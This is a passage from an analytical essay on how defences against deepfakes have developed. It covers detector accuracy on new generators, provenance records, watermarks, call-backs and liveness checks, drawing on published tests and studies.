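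The obstacles providers describe closely match the terms of the investment condition. High technical costs and a shortage of realistic training data raise C, the cost of the research. Unclear regulation limits D, the amount buyers will spend. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, but companies in the industry aren't sure how it applies to deepfakes. As a result, platforms take a "wait and see" approach, according to the study, as quoted by Biometric Update. Some American providers also struggle to sell to British public bodies because they must first join government purchasing frameworks.

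Another barrier is that providers measure accuracy in different ways and on different data, so buyers can't easily compare products. Buyers who can't tell which detectors are better have little reason to pay more for them, so makers have less reason to improve them. Energy labels eased the same problem for appliances. A trusted public test could do the same for detectors, at far less cost than paying for the detectors themselves.

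### Patents and papers

Popp could measure how patenting responded to energy prices because patent offices have classes for solar cells and heat pumps. Deepfake defence has no patent series as clearly defined. *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (the United Nations agency for patents and related rights), counts patents on generative AI as a whole. It reports that published inventions roughly doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025, after average growth of 43 per cent a year since 2014. The count may include some protective inventions, but most of these patents cover the technology that makes fakes possible and were filed for its legitimate uses. Defensive patents would have had to double in 2025 to keep pace with them.

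A law firm's count in Bar and Bench's *How to (NOT) get away with Deepfakes* shows a sharp rise in 2021 and 2022 in patent filings that "may encompass deepfakes". Its lawyers examined only a few of the applications. Most of those concerned detection, prevention and forensic analysis, but a search that broad probably also catches filings for deepfake generators, so a proper count is still needed. If the rise is real, it came four or five years after the first deepfakes and before voice cloning became cheap.

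Patent data can't yet show much about the response to recent fraud. Because applications are usually published after 18 months, most of the inventions WIPO counts for 2025 date from mid-2023 to mid-2024. If an inventor read about the Arup fraud in February 2024 and filed an application a year later, it would not appear in the records until the second half of 2026. Researchers publish papers much sooner, and their output on deepfake detection has grown since 2017. But a paper is even further than a patent from a product a bank can install.

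These counts can't show whether rising misuse caused the growth in detection. It might have, but the same advances in machine learning made both generators and detectors easier to build, and investors were putting money into AI companies of almost every kind. A causal test, like the one the shale boom made possible for gas prices, would need an event that increased misuse in some places before others. If a voice-cloning tool were released in a few languages before the rest, researchers might be able to test whether inventors in the affected countries then began to patent more defences than inventors elsewhere.

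### Who paid, and how long it took

The dates of the main steps are clearer than their causes. The table measures lag in calendar years from the first deepfakes in 2017 to the start or launch of each step, so it leaves out the time needed to reach wide use.

| Date | Step | Who paid | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | DARPA, the US military's research agency, starts its Media Forensics programme | US government | −1 year |
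| 2017 | Reddit users post the first deepfakes | (risk signal) | 0 |
| 2019–20 | Deepfake Detection Challenge, an open contest for researchers | Facebook, with Microsoft, Amazon and others | 2–3 years |
| 2021–22 | Companies form the C2PA coalition and publish the first version of its provenance standard | Adobe, Microsoft and other members | 4–5 years |
| 2023 | Google launches SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated content | Google | 6 years |
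| 2024 | UK Deepfake Detection Challenge | UK government, with help from Microsoft and Amazon | 7 years |
| February 2026 | UK framework for evaluating detection tools | UK government | 9 years |
| November 2026 | TikTok launches its likeness detection tool globally | TikTok | 9 years |

DARPA was already funding research into manipulated images and video when deepfakes appeared, so specialists and methods were available at once. This is an exception to Miao and Popp's finding that people adapt only after damage, but it supports their suggestion that governments may have to fund such work early.

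Governments and large companies that earn their money elsewhere paid for every step in the table, and specialist sellers of detection software paid for none. Google can recover the cost of a watermark through the rest of its business, as Amazon did with secure payments, but small detection firms have no other business to cover such costs. The growth of these firms is the clearest sign of a market response, although others have produced the shared standards and public tests that could help them sell their software.

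The lags depend heavily on the starting point. Measured from late 2022, when voice cloning became cheap, SynthID took less than a year, the UK framework a little over three years and TikTok's tool about four. The later date is fairer for fraud, which needs cheap and convincing fakes. The harm from sexual images began in 2017, so the longer lags apply to them.

A Home Office official proposed the first British detection challenge in late 2023, and teams were showing their results by July 2024, according to the Accelerated Capability Environment's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024). Participants had eight weeks and about two million real and synthetic files. They made 17 submissions, and the organisers chose six teams to demonstrate their work. Some of the tools were existing products, which helps explain the speed, and others were early prototypes.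 Four teams' tools had gone on to benchmark tests and user trials by the time the government published its case study.

Common standards took longer. In early February 2026 the British government announced that it would develop a framework to test detectors against fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. By the end of the month, more than two years after the official proposed a contest, it described the framework as launched and said standards for industry would follow once the tests were complete. *Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta* (Gupta, 2024), given to the US Senate by the head of DeepMedia, states that advances in generators typically reach users in six to 12 months. Gupta sells detection tools and has an interest in making the problem seem urgent, but even at 12 months per advance, two rounds of improvement would have reached criminals between the proposal and the framework.

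TikTok's tool lets politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI-generated content that uses their image without consent, according to AFP's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). YouTube has a similar tool for creators. TikTok presented the launch as preparation for the 2027 elections in Italy, France and Greece, and the launch came three months after EU rules on labelling deepfakes began to take effect. Elections and regulation therefore look like stronger motives than victims' losses. TikTok is introducing the tool gradually, so some of the public figures it is meant for will have to wait for it.

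## Tests of detection tools against new generators

A company that buys a detector needs it to work on future fakes as well as existing ones. Whether it will depends on how much accuracy the detector loses when criminals switch to a new generator, and on how soon its makers can restore that accuracy. Both affect T, the tool's useful life in the investment condition. The growing number of detection firms doesn't show how well their tools will work on new generators.

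### How a detector works

Developers collect a large set of files, label each one real or fake, and train a model to separate the two groups as well as possible. They don't specify which features it should use, so it may learn from blurred edges around a swapped face or from faint regularities that a generator leaves throughout an image. The trained model gives each new file a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the user treats anything above a chosen threshold as fake.

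A detection model learns to recognize traces left by the generators in its training data, and a later generator may not leave them. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, report a likely case from BitMind, the detection company where they work. Their image detector was almost perfect on 18 of 21 generators but much worse on one that builds images in an unusual way. They suspect this generator doesn't leave a trace the detector relied on but have not confirmed it.

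A detector's sensitivity is the share of fakes it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of real files it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a file raises both.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real file. If three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two real files score 0.5 and 0.2, the fake scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

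A detector with a high AUC can still miss many fakes if its threshold is too high. On a set of 36 generators, Miyachi and Uys's image detector had an AUC of 0.995, but at its standard threshold it caught only 86.3 per cent of the fakes. For one generator it caught 41 per cent, despite an AUC of 0.98. That generator's fakes nearly always scored higher than the real images, but most still fell below the threshold.

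### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a platform checks 100,000 files, of which 100 are fake, using a tool that catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real files. The tool flags 95 of the fakes and 4,995 of the 99,900 real files, so under 2 per cent of its 5,090 alarms are correct.

If half of the 100,000 files were fake, the same tool would raise 47,500 correct alarms and 2,500 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alarms would be right. A vendor can therefore quote an honest accuracy figure from a test with equal numbers of real and fake files, but the buyer can still find that nearly every alarm is false.

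A higher threshold reduces false alarms but can let most fakes through. When Miyachi and Uys set their video detector to flag only 1 per cent of real clips, it caught 24 per cent of the fakes in a collection of videos that had circulated online. On the platform above, those rates would mean 24 correct alarms and 999 false ones, which would leave staff with far fewer files to check.

### From the laboratory to social media

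*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected videos, recordings and images from 88 websites, in 52 languages, that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. It tested published open-source detectors on this material, both as supplied and after further training on 60 per cent of the collection, along with 22 commercial models from seven organisations.

| AUC | Best open-source detector, on its original test data | Same detector, on 2024 material | Best open-source detector after further training | Best commercial detector |
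|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues put the average fall in AUC at 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images, but their scores for the three video detectors imply a fall of 41 per cent, from 0.93 to 0.55. That percentage understates the loss because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the video detectors lost nearly nine tenths of their advantage over guessing.

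Further training recovered much of the loss for video and audio, so old training data was a large part of the problem. But the detectors were trained and tested on fakes from the same year, which are easier to detect than the next year's.

No commercial detector reached 90 per cent accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues give as a minimum for trained human analysts. They inferred that figure from a disagreement rate of less than 10 per cent among their labellers, so it measures agreement rather than accuracy. The labellers could also search the web for the original of a clip, while the software had only the file. The commercial audio result is probably too high, because when the labellers couldn't trace a recording's source, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors flagged it.

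### Results on newer images, video and voices

The best evidence of gradual decline in detection performance comes from the social network X, where users can attach corrective notes to misleading posts. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) used these notes to identify 10,866 AI-generated images posted between 2023 and 2025, and matched them with the same number of authentic ones. They tested six tools without retraining them, including both specialist detectors and general AI models that can interpret images. The table shows four of these tools.

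| Tool | Type | Sensitivity, early 2023 | Sensitivity, late 2025 | False positive rate, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | Specialist detector | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| B-Free | Specialist detector | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 | General model | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General model | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

The tools got worse at recognising newer fakes. They did not simply become more cautious about flagging images, because false positive rates stayed roughly level over the three years. Gemma's lead is suspect because Chrysidis and colleagues also used Gemma to help decide which images were AI-generated. The collection also contains only fakes that somebody noticed, and the tools might do worse on those that nobody did.

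Newer training data and designs seem to help detectors considerably. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) retrained RINE, B-Free and two other detectors on a common set of images, then tested them on 14 generators released after December 2024, including Midjourney v7 and GPT-Image-2. Their AUCs were between 0.825 and 0.888, and a new design called FOX reached 0.934. FOX scored 0.961 across all 33 generators in the study, so it performed only modestly worse on the newest ones. The test used benchmark images rather than images people had posted on X, and FOX's developers ran it.

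The results for video look much worse. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 dataset of manipulated faces, on 2,420 fake clips of people speaking in public and 271 real clips. The fakes came from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The detector that did best on an earlier set of face fakes, with an AUC of 0.943, scored 0.498 on the new clips. The highest score on the new clips was 0.697. One detector had an AUC of 0.136 on videos from Grok Imagine, so it usually rated real clips as more likely to be fake than the generated ones.

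This test was harsh because the detectors had been trained on altered faces, whereas these clips were entirely synthetic. Shykula and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the old training data. They did not test commercial detectors, which their makers have a reason to keep up to date.

Shykula and colleagues also had about 118 student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, judge five-second clips without sound. The volunteers recognised 76.0 per cent of the real clips and 52.6 per cent of the fakes, an average accuracy of 64 per cent. They called only 24 per cent of the real clips fake, so people guessing at that rate would have caught about 24 per cent of the fakes. Shykula and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic in calling 52.6 per cent barely above chance. The volunteers did no better than guessing on clips that one generator, LTX 2.3, had made from a real opening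 frame, catching 25.2 per cent. Three of the detectors had AUCs of about 0.8 on those clips, so software can pick up traces that people can't see.

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of fake photographs of faces and found that untrained people often performed close to chance at identifying them.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated a 2021 listening game with 1,768 players and 138 voice generators. Players caught 71.2 per cent of the fakes, slightly below the 72.9 per cent in 2021, but accepted only 64.1 per cent of the real recordings, down from 72.7 per cent. This loss of trust in real speech is a harm from deepfakes that a count of successful frauds would not include.

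The detector that ran alongside the game was right 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95.5 per cent in 2021. Its accuracy fell to about 84 per cent on voices from systems built like language models. The overall result probably overstates how well detectors handle new generators, because Müller and Choong used an in-house detector trained partly on private data, which may have included output from some of the same generators. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice detection. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight existing detectors on 53,628 recordings, most of them from newer voice generators, and found a large drop in accuracy.

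Buyers have few independent comparisons of commercial tools on recent fakes. A leaderboard run by the company Podonos listed 28 voice detectors in October 2026, 18 of them commercial. The paper about it, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), promotes the vendor that came first. For images and video, Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, summarises a blinded test of six publicly available tools, including one from BitMind. Professional investigators clearly outperformed all six tools. The AI classifiers among the tools rarely flagged real material as fake but missed many deepfakes.

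Government tests could help buyers more. The British Home Office organised benchmark tests and a live exercise in January 2026, according to CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*. The UK government says more than 350 experts were involved. As of early December 2026, no scores from these tests or from the evaluation framework that followed in February appear to be public. The US Department of Homeland Security has released figures from its own tests and plans to repeat the tests and name the products, according to Singal's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (2026).

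### How long accuracy takes to return

New generators arrive every few weeks. The seven video generators that Shykula and colleagues chose appeared over eight months, about one every six weeks. The 14 image generators in the FOX test appeared over at most 23 months, or one every seven weeks. For an earlier period, *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) used a benchmark of 36 image generators released from 2017 to 2024, roughly one every three months. All three sets include only generators that researchers picked, so the true rate of release is higher. But some releases are small updates, and criminals may use only a few of the new generators.

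Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a detector loses with each new generator. In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) trained small detectors on datasets from 2018 to 2024 in order of release, and tested them at each stage on the later datasets. Over more than 600 runs, the average AUC on future datasets stayed close to 0.5. They propose that each generator leaves a unique signature, so no detector can recognise the next one without new training.

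BitMind's detectors from November 2025 still had AUCs of 0.842 for images and 0.864 for video on recent generators absent from their training. A new generator usually shares some traces with older ones. Some tests use datasets that switch between videos of faces and general pictures, so their results don't isolate the effect of new generators from that of new subjects.

Once developers have examples from a new generator, retraining can be quick. Fontana and colleagues could update a detector up to 155 times faster than they could retrain it on all the data, but it lost some accuracy. One model reached an AUC of 0.960 with full retraining, 0.932 with the best updating method, and only 0.777 when they simply trained it on each new dataset in turn, because it became worse at detecting older fakes.

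Developers may not need many examples either. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on 71 real clips and 71 fakes from a single generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.968 on Grok Imagine and from 0.766 to 0.956 on Google's Veo 3.1, although it had trained on neither. It got no better at detecting fakes from Kling 3.0. When they used fakes from LTX 2.3 instead, the average AUC across all the generators fell slightly. A little new data can therefore restore a lot of accuracy, but developers can't easily tell in advance which data will help. Varied data seems to be a safer choice. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), more varied training data raised detection of one commercial service's voices from 76 to 92 per cent.

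Nobody appears to have published a recovery time, meaning the number of days between a generator's release and the point at which a detector in everyday use catches its output as reliably as it caught older fakes. Miyachi and Uys come closest, having tested versions of BitMind's detectors from different dates on the same recent material. BitMind builds these detectors from a running competition that pays some participants to produce new fakes and others to detect them.

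| Version | Image AUC | Video AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 (11th for images, 29th for video) | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| 15 April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

In just over five months, the chance that BitMind would rate a real file as more likely to be fake than an actual fake fell by 38 per cent for images and 53 per cent for video. Some of this improvement may have come from better designs rather than newer data. The test doesn't show how long each generator had been available before BitMind could detect it. It also doesn't show how accurate the November version had been on the fakes of its own time, so we can't tell whether the recovery was complete.

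The tested versions were 65 to 94 days apart. If BitMind made no other updates, about two major video generators would have appeared between one version and the next.

A detector can remain useful during such a gap. Miyachi and Uys ran the April versions, unchanged, on fakes that participants had made in late June and early July specifically to fool detectors. The detectors caught 92.3 per cent of the images and 80.0 per cent of the videos, with little change over the three weeks. The test included no real files, so it could not measure the false positive rate, and all of these results come from a company assessing its own product. Still, these results and the slow decline on X suggest that detectors usually lose accuracy over months or years.

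A detector is therefore more like a subscription than a single invention. In the earlier illustration, the firm abandoned a tool with a two-year life because its expected return was £12 million and the research cost £15 million. Suppose the firm could spend £6 million a year on retraining to keep a successful tool working for six years. It would keep £14 million of the £20 million it collects each year, so its expected return would be 0.3 × £14m × 6 = £25.2 million. The project would pay, provided customers kept paying for updates and the retraining kept working.

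### A detector as one piece of evidence

Defenders of detection reply that nobody should rely on a detector alone. Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), written after a workshop with journalists, recommends treating detectors as part of a wider process rather than as final proof of what is real. An editor can combine a detector's score with a clip's source, its claimed location and other footage of the same event. The guide also warns that an authentic photograph can carry a false caption, which no detector would flag.

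Newsrooms also check material that is already under suspicion, so a larger share of it is fake. At its standard threshold, BitMind's video detector caught 58 per cent of the fakes in the 2024 collection and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the real clips. If half of the clips an editor checks are fake, about 81 per cent of the clips the detector flags would be fake. About a third of the clips it passes would also be fake, so a pass would not establish that a clip is real.

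A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. In the platform example, a second tool with the same error rates but unrelated errors would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only 250 of the 4,995 false ones, raising the share of alarms that are correct from under 2 per cent to 27 per cent. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) found that different detector designs fail on different voice generators. But tools trained on similar data are likely to share many errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Human judgement can also help, although *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites evidence that a wrong answer from the software can push people towards the wrong decision.

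The argument is even stronger for banks. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 payment requests by phone, of which 100 use a cloned voice, and has the tool that catches 95 per cent of fakes. Ringing back every customer for three minutes each would take 5,000 hours. Ringing back only the 5,090 that the tool flags would take about 255 hours and still stop 95 of the frauds. Although 98 per cent of the alarms are false, this hardly matters because each takes only a short phone call to check.

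However, this arrangement fails when a new generator appears. If the tool's sensitivity drops to 40 per cent, close to RINE's result on images from late 2025, the bank stops 40 frauds instead of 95. Staff would not notice the failure, because the number of alarms falls only from 5,090 to 5,035. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes the same danger for any detector with a fixed threshold and no labelled examples from new generators.

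Spot checks would not reveal the problem quickly either. Among the roughly 95,000 requests that the tool passed, 60 would be fraudulent, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one fraudulent request on average. To detect the decline before customers lost money, the bank would have to test the tool regularly on fakes from the latest generators.

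## Provenance and authentication in everyday use

Signed records and calls to a known phone number don't depend on how convincing a fake is, so unlike detectors, they don't have to be adapted to each new generator. Cryptographers worked out digital signatures in the 1970s, and companies were calling people back to confirm instructions long before anyone could clone a voice, so most of the research behind these defences was done before deepfakes appeared. The rest of the lag is diffusion, so the evidence that matters is how often the tools work when ordinary people and companies use them.

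### One photograph and its record

A press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera runs the image through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second image that produces the same string.

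The camera then writes a manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The camera's statements give its model, the time and perhaps the location, and the hash ties them to this image. The camera signs the manifest with a private key stored in the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce it. A certificate links the public key to the camera's maker and is signed by an authority that verification software trusts. The camera may also ask an outside service for a timestamp.

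When an editor at the newspaper crops the picture, the file's hash changes and no longer matches the camera's manifest. If the editing software supports the standard, it adds a second, separately signed manifest that lists the crop and refers back to the camera's manifest. Otherwise, the chain of signed manifests ends with the camera's.

The newspaper then posts the photograph on a social network, which compresses it again and usually removes the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots and most upload paths strip the credentials. A reader who saves the picture may get a file without the record, even though the photographer and the editor did everything right.

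If the record survives, a program called a validator recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks the signatures and certificates. A valid result means that someone with an accepted key signed the record's statements and that nobody has changed the protected parts since. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a valid result can't reveal unrecorded edits or show that the scene was real. If the photographer had pointed the camera at a screen showing an AI-generated flood, the camera would have signed that picture too.

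A missing provenance record leaves a picture's origin open, but it is stronger grounds for suspicion when more genuine pictures carry records. For example, a set of 1,000 photographs might include 100 fakes, all without records. If 1 per cent of the 900 genuine photographs carry a record, 991 photographs have none, and 10.1 per cent of those are fake, almost the same as the 10 per cent share in the whole set. If 90 per cent of the genuine ones carry a record, only 190 photographs have none, and 53 per cent of those are fake.

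Few genuine photographs carry a provenance signature so far. Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, in October 2023. Sony added signing to some cameras in June 2025 and Google to the Pixel 10 phone that August, according to the marketing company Makeinfluence. A summary of PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026) suggests that Apple was only beginning to engage with the effort in October 2026. Public bodies are at an early stage too. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced the same month that the British government was trialling the technology on some of its own content.

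### When the checks themselves fail

Even a record that survives may mislead. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. They conclude that people shouldn't yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

Their clearest example involves the Nikon Z6 III, a camera that Adam Horshack showed could be used to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have warned every validator not to trust it. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the image's signature as valid, while another approved validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, because asking an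 outside service about a certificate can reveal who is looking at which picture.

Some records could be altered even without a stolen or misused key. The standard lets a camera exclude part of a file from the hash so that users can later remove private details, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the location with a false one, which an approved validator displayed without warning. They also found that an attacker could swap a record's timestamp undetected.

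Genuine records can also fail authentication checks. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed its check in January 2025 but failed a year later, even though nobody had altered the file. It failed partly because certificates expire. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a provenance record that lasts only one year isn't much use to them.

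Golaszewski and colleagues trace the faults to how the standard uses cryptography, not to the cryptography itself, which they call "battle tested". Better rules and validators could therefore fix them. The January 2026 version of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns. Product approval also relies largely on what companies report about themselves. The invention was early, but parts of the engineering are still unfinished. The first section's assumption that an open standard has a long useful life holds only if somebody maintains the standard.

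### How a watermark works

A watermark avoids one weakness of a signed record because its signal is in the content rather than attached to it. For images, Google's SynthID uses two neural networks trained together. One makes changes to the picture too slight for people to see, and the other learns to find them, even after common edits. A program can then look for the pattern without the original picture.

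To watermark text, software adjusts the choice of words rather than pixels. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among several plausible candidates. In a simple scheme, the software uses a secret key to divide the candidates at each step into two groups that look random to anyone without the key, and the model slightly favours one group. To detect the watermark, a program with the key counts how many tokens came from the favoured group. SynthID uses a more elaborate version of this scheme.

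Marked text is much easier to detect in longer passages. Ordinary text would draw about half its tokens from the favoured group. If marked text draws 60 per cent, a marked passage of 50 tokens contains about 30 favoured ones, but roughly 10 per cent of unmarked passages of that length reach that number by chance. At 200 tokens, a marked passage contains about 120, and only about 0.3 per cent of unmarked passages reach that. Paraphrasing replaces many of the marked tokens and weakens the signal.

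A watermark reader needs the matching key or network, so it can recognise only content from generators that use its mark. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service for broadcasters, compared the public readers available after summer 2026. Google's covers content from Google's tools. OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, Google's watermark, but its reader checks only OpenAI's content and couldn't yet handle video. Meta's and TikTok's readers each look for their own company's marks. Someone with a suspicious picture may therefore have to try several websites, and even if none of them finds a mark, the picture could still have come from a generator that doesn't add one.

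Watermarks can also become undetectable when an image is copied or edited. EBU Spotlight found that Google's watermark reader missed a generated image photographed from a screen. A Reuters analysis in July found that Meta's reader missed some of Meta's own images after cropping, one of the most common edits. If a watermark reader is public, a forger can keep altering a file until the reader no longer recognises it. Keeping the reader private would prevent this, but then the public couldn't use it.

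Signed records and watermarks work better together. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* explains that a watermark holds little information but can survive a screenshot and point to a fuller record stored elsewhere. If the two disagree, an investigator has a reason to look further. But the combination only helps if the platform showing the picture reads at least one of them.

### What platforms do with the marks

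For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters posted a video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms in October 2025, after confirming that it carried Content Credentials. All eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description they had to open.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, used a larger sample the same month, posting 516 images and videos on five platforms. It repeated the exercise with more than 200 items in March 2026.

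| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | None kept the record, and one described the clip as "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 labelled (33%), with Pinterest best at 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 items on the same five | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |

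Every platform except Instagram improved in the only five months between the two Indicator tests, so the low starting point doesn't mean the system can't work. But all of the test material came from large companies that had promised to help identify it, and nobody had tried to remove the marks. The rates for material from a determined fraudster would be lower, probably close to zero for platforms that rely on metadata alone.

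IPTC (2026), the standards body for news media, found that the failures in March happened because companies were writing and reading different formats. OpenAI and Google labelled images as AI-generated in C2PA manifests, but they used different versions of the specification. Meta put a similar label in the older metadata that news photographers use. LinkedIn read C2PA manifests and recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's and Meta's material but missed Google's. LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one generator out of three, which probably explains why both scored 67 per cent. Instagram seemed to read only the older metadata. IPTC recommends that every generator write both formats, which requires no new invention.

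A platform that reads a mark also may not show it to users. Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) traces one marked image across several platforms. LinkedIn showed a credentials symbol automatically. On Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, a label appeared after the poster chose to disclose the use of AI, which someone trying to deceive others won't do. YouTube says it adds a notice when valid credentials indicate that a whole video is AI-made, so a real video with one altered face might not trigger it.

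Incomplete labelling may itself do some harm, because a viewer who learns to expect labels may assume an unlabelled picture is real. In the March test on Instagram, that viewer would have been wrong about 90 of the 105 images.

TikTok took a seat on the C2PA steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), and that year it also launched a preview of a public reader for content made with the tools of its owner, ByteDance. But TikTok's likeness tool, as AFP reported, covers only public figures, so a teacher or shop owner whose face appears in a fake advertisement still has to find the video before reporting it.

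### Checking the person instead of the picture

Fraud usually depends on a person's identity, so the victim can often check who is asking instead of judging the video. The defence Arup needed was a call-back, which works only if the employee dials a number already in the company's records. A number given in the message could reach the fraudster.

A call-back can still fail if a criminal has persuaded the phone company to move the number to another SIM card, or if an employee skips the call because a supposed director is demanding immediate payment. To deal with skipped calls, a company can set its payment system to require approval for large transfers from a second person, who has to make the call. At Arup, where fifteen transfers went out within a week, this rule would have given staff several chances to stop.

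Device-bound keys verify a person's identity with cryptography instead of a call. The private key sits in a secure chip in a phone, laptop or small plug-in device and never leaves it. When someone signs in, the website sends a random number, the person unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number together with the website's address. If a criminal has lured the person to an imitation website, the device signs the wrong address and the real website rejects the signature. Even a perfect copy of the person's face doesn't help the criminal, because the website doesn't use faces to verify identity.

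The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) favours such methods in its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, revised in 2025, which set three levels of assurance. At the middle level, a service must offer at least one option that resists imitation websites. At the highest, it must require one, with a key that can't be copied off the device. Keys that people sync between devices through a cloud account are more convenient, but NIST accepts them at the middle level and not at the highest.

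The weak point is account recovery. People lose phones, and if a help desk restores access to anyone with a familiar voice, an attacker can get in with a deepfake. Keys also protect only the actions that require them. If an instruction given over video is enough to move money, securing the finance chief's email login won't stop a deepfaked request.

Authentication is harder when a customer opens a new account, because the bank doesn't yet have a key or a trusted number for them. Many services ask for a photograph of an identity document and a short video of the applicant's face, then run a liveness check to see whether a live person is present. Some programs look for the flat surface of a printed photograph or the edges of a mask. Others have the person turn their head, or flash colours on the screen and look for the reflection on the skin.

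These liveness checks perform worse in independent tests than sellers' own figures suggest. In 2023 NIST used nine kinds of disguise and deception to test 82 programs from 45 developers that judge liveness from images alone. Some developers' programs caught two or three kinds, but none caught all nine.

Those tests covered things held up or worn in front of a camera. In an injection attack, the criminal uses software that imitates a camera to feed synthetic video directly into the bank's app. The app then has no paper or mask to detect, and a criminal using a real-time face swap can turn their head on request.

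The better defence is to examine the device. The bank's app can check whether somebody has modified it, whether it is running on a simulated phone, and whether the video came from a physical sensor. NIST's 2025 guidelines require services that check identity remotely to guard against injected and forged media as well as masks. Like C2PA, the bank needs hardware that can prove a picture came through its lens. This is easier to prove on a recent phone than in a web browser on an old laptop, but a bank that refuses old laptops turns away honest customers who have no other device.

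### Why provenance spreads slowly

A company that introduces call-backs is better protected the same day, even if no other company does the same, whereas a photograph's signature helps a viewer only if the camera signs the image, the editing software adds its changes to the signed record, the platform keeps that record and the viewer checks it.

The share of viewings in which a provenance record helps is the product of the shares at each step. In a hypothetical example, 10 per cent of photographs start with a signature, half of those keep a valid record through editing, platforms preserve 20 per cent of those records, and 10 per cent of viewers check them. The record then helps in 0.1 per cent of viewings. If every camera maker adopted the standard and nothing else changed, the figure would rise to 1 per cent. If every platform also kept the records, it would reach 5 per cent.

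Each participant therefore has a reason to wait for the others. A camera maker pays for a secure chip and years of certificate management, and sees little return while platforms discard the records. A platform gains little from displaying records that few photographs carry. Most of the benefit goes to viewers, who pay neither of them, so companies at every step capture little of the value they create. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and only lacked the will. That is believable for the large platforms, given how simple some of the March failures were, but these incentives would produce that lack of will.

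Some people have good reasons to resist provenance records. Masnick (2026), writing for Techdirt, describes a scenario from the human rights organisation WITNESS in which a documentary maker secretly passes footage of corporate wrongdoing to journalists. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If those details reach the file, the record could expose her, even though she never used AI. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules, so the scenario is more an argument for limiting what records contain than for abandoning them. But this conflicts with the security advice, because letting people remove details after signing made the Pixel's location data easy to forge. Golaszewski and colleagues propose handling such removals with additional signatures instead.

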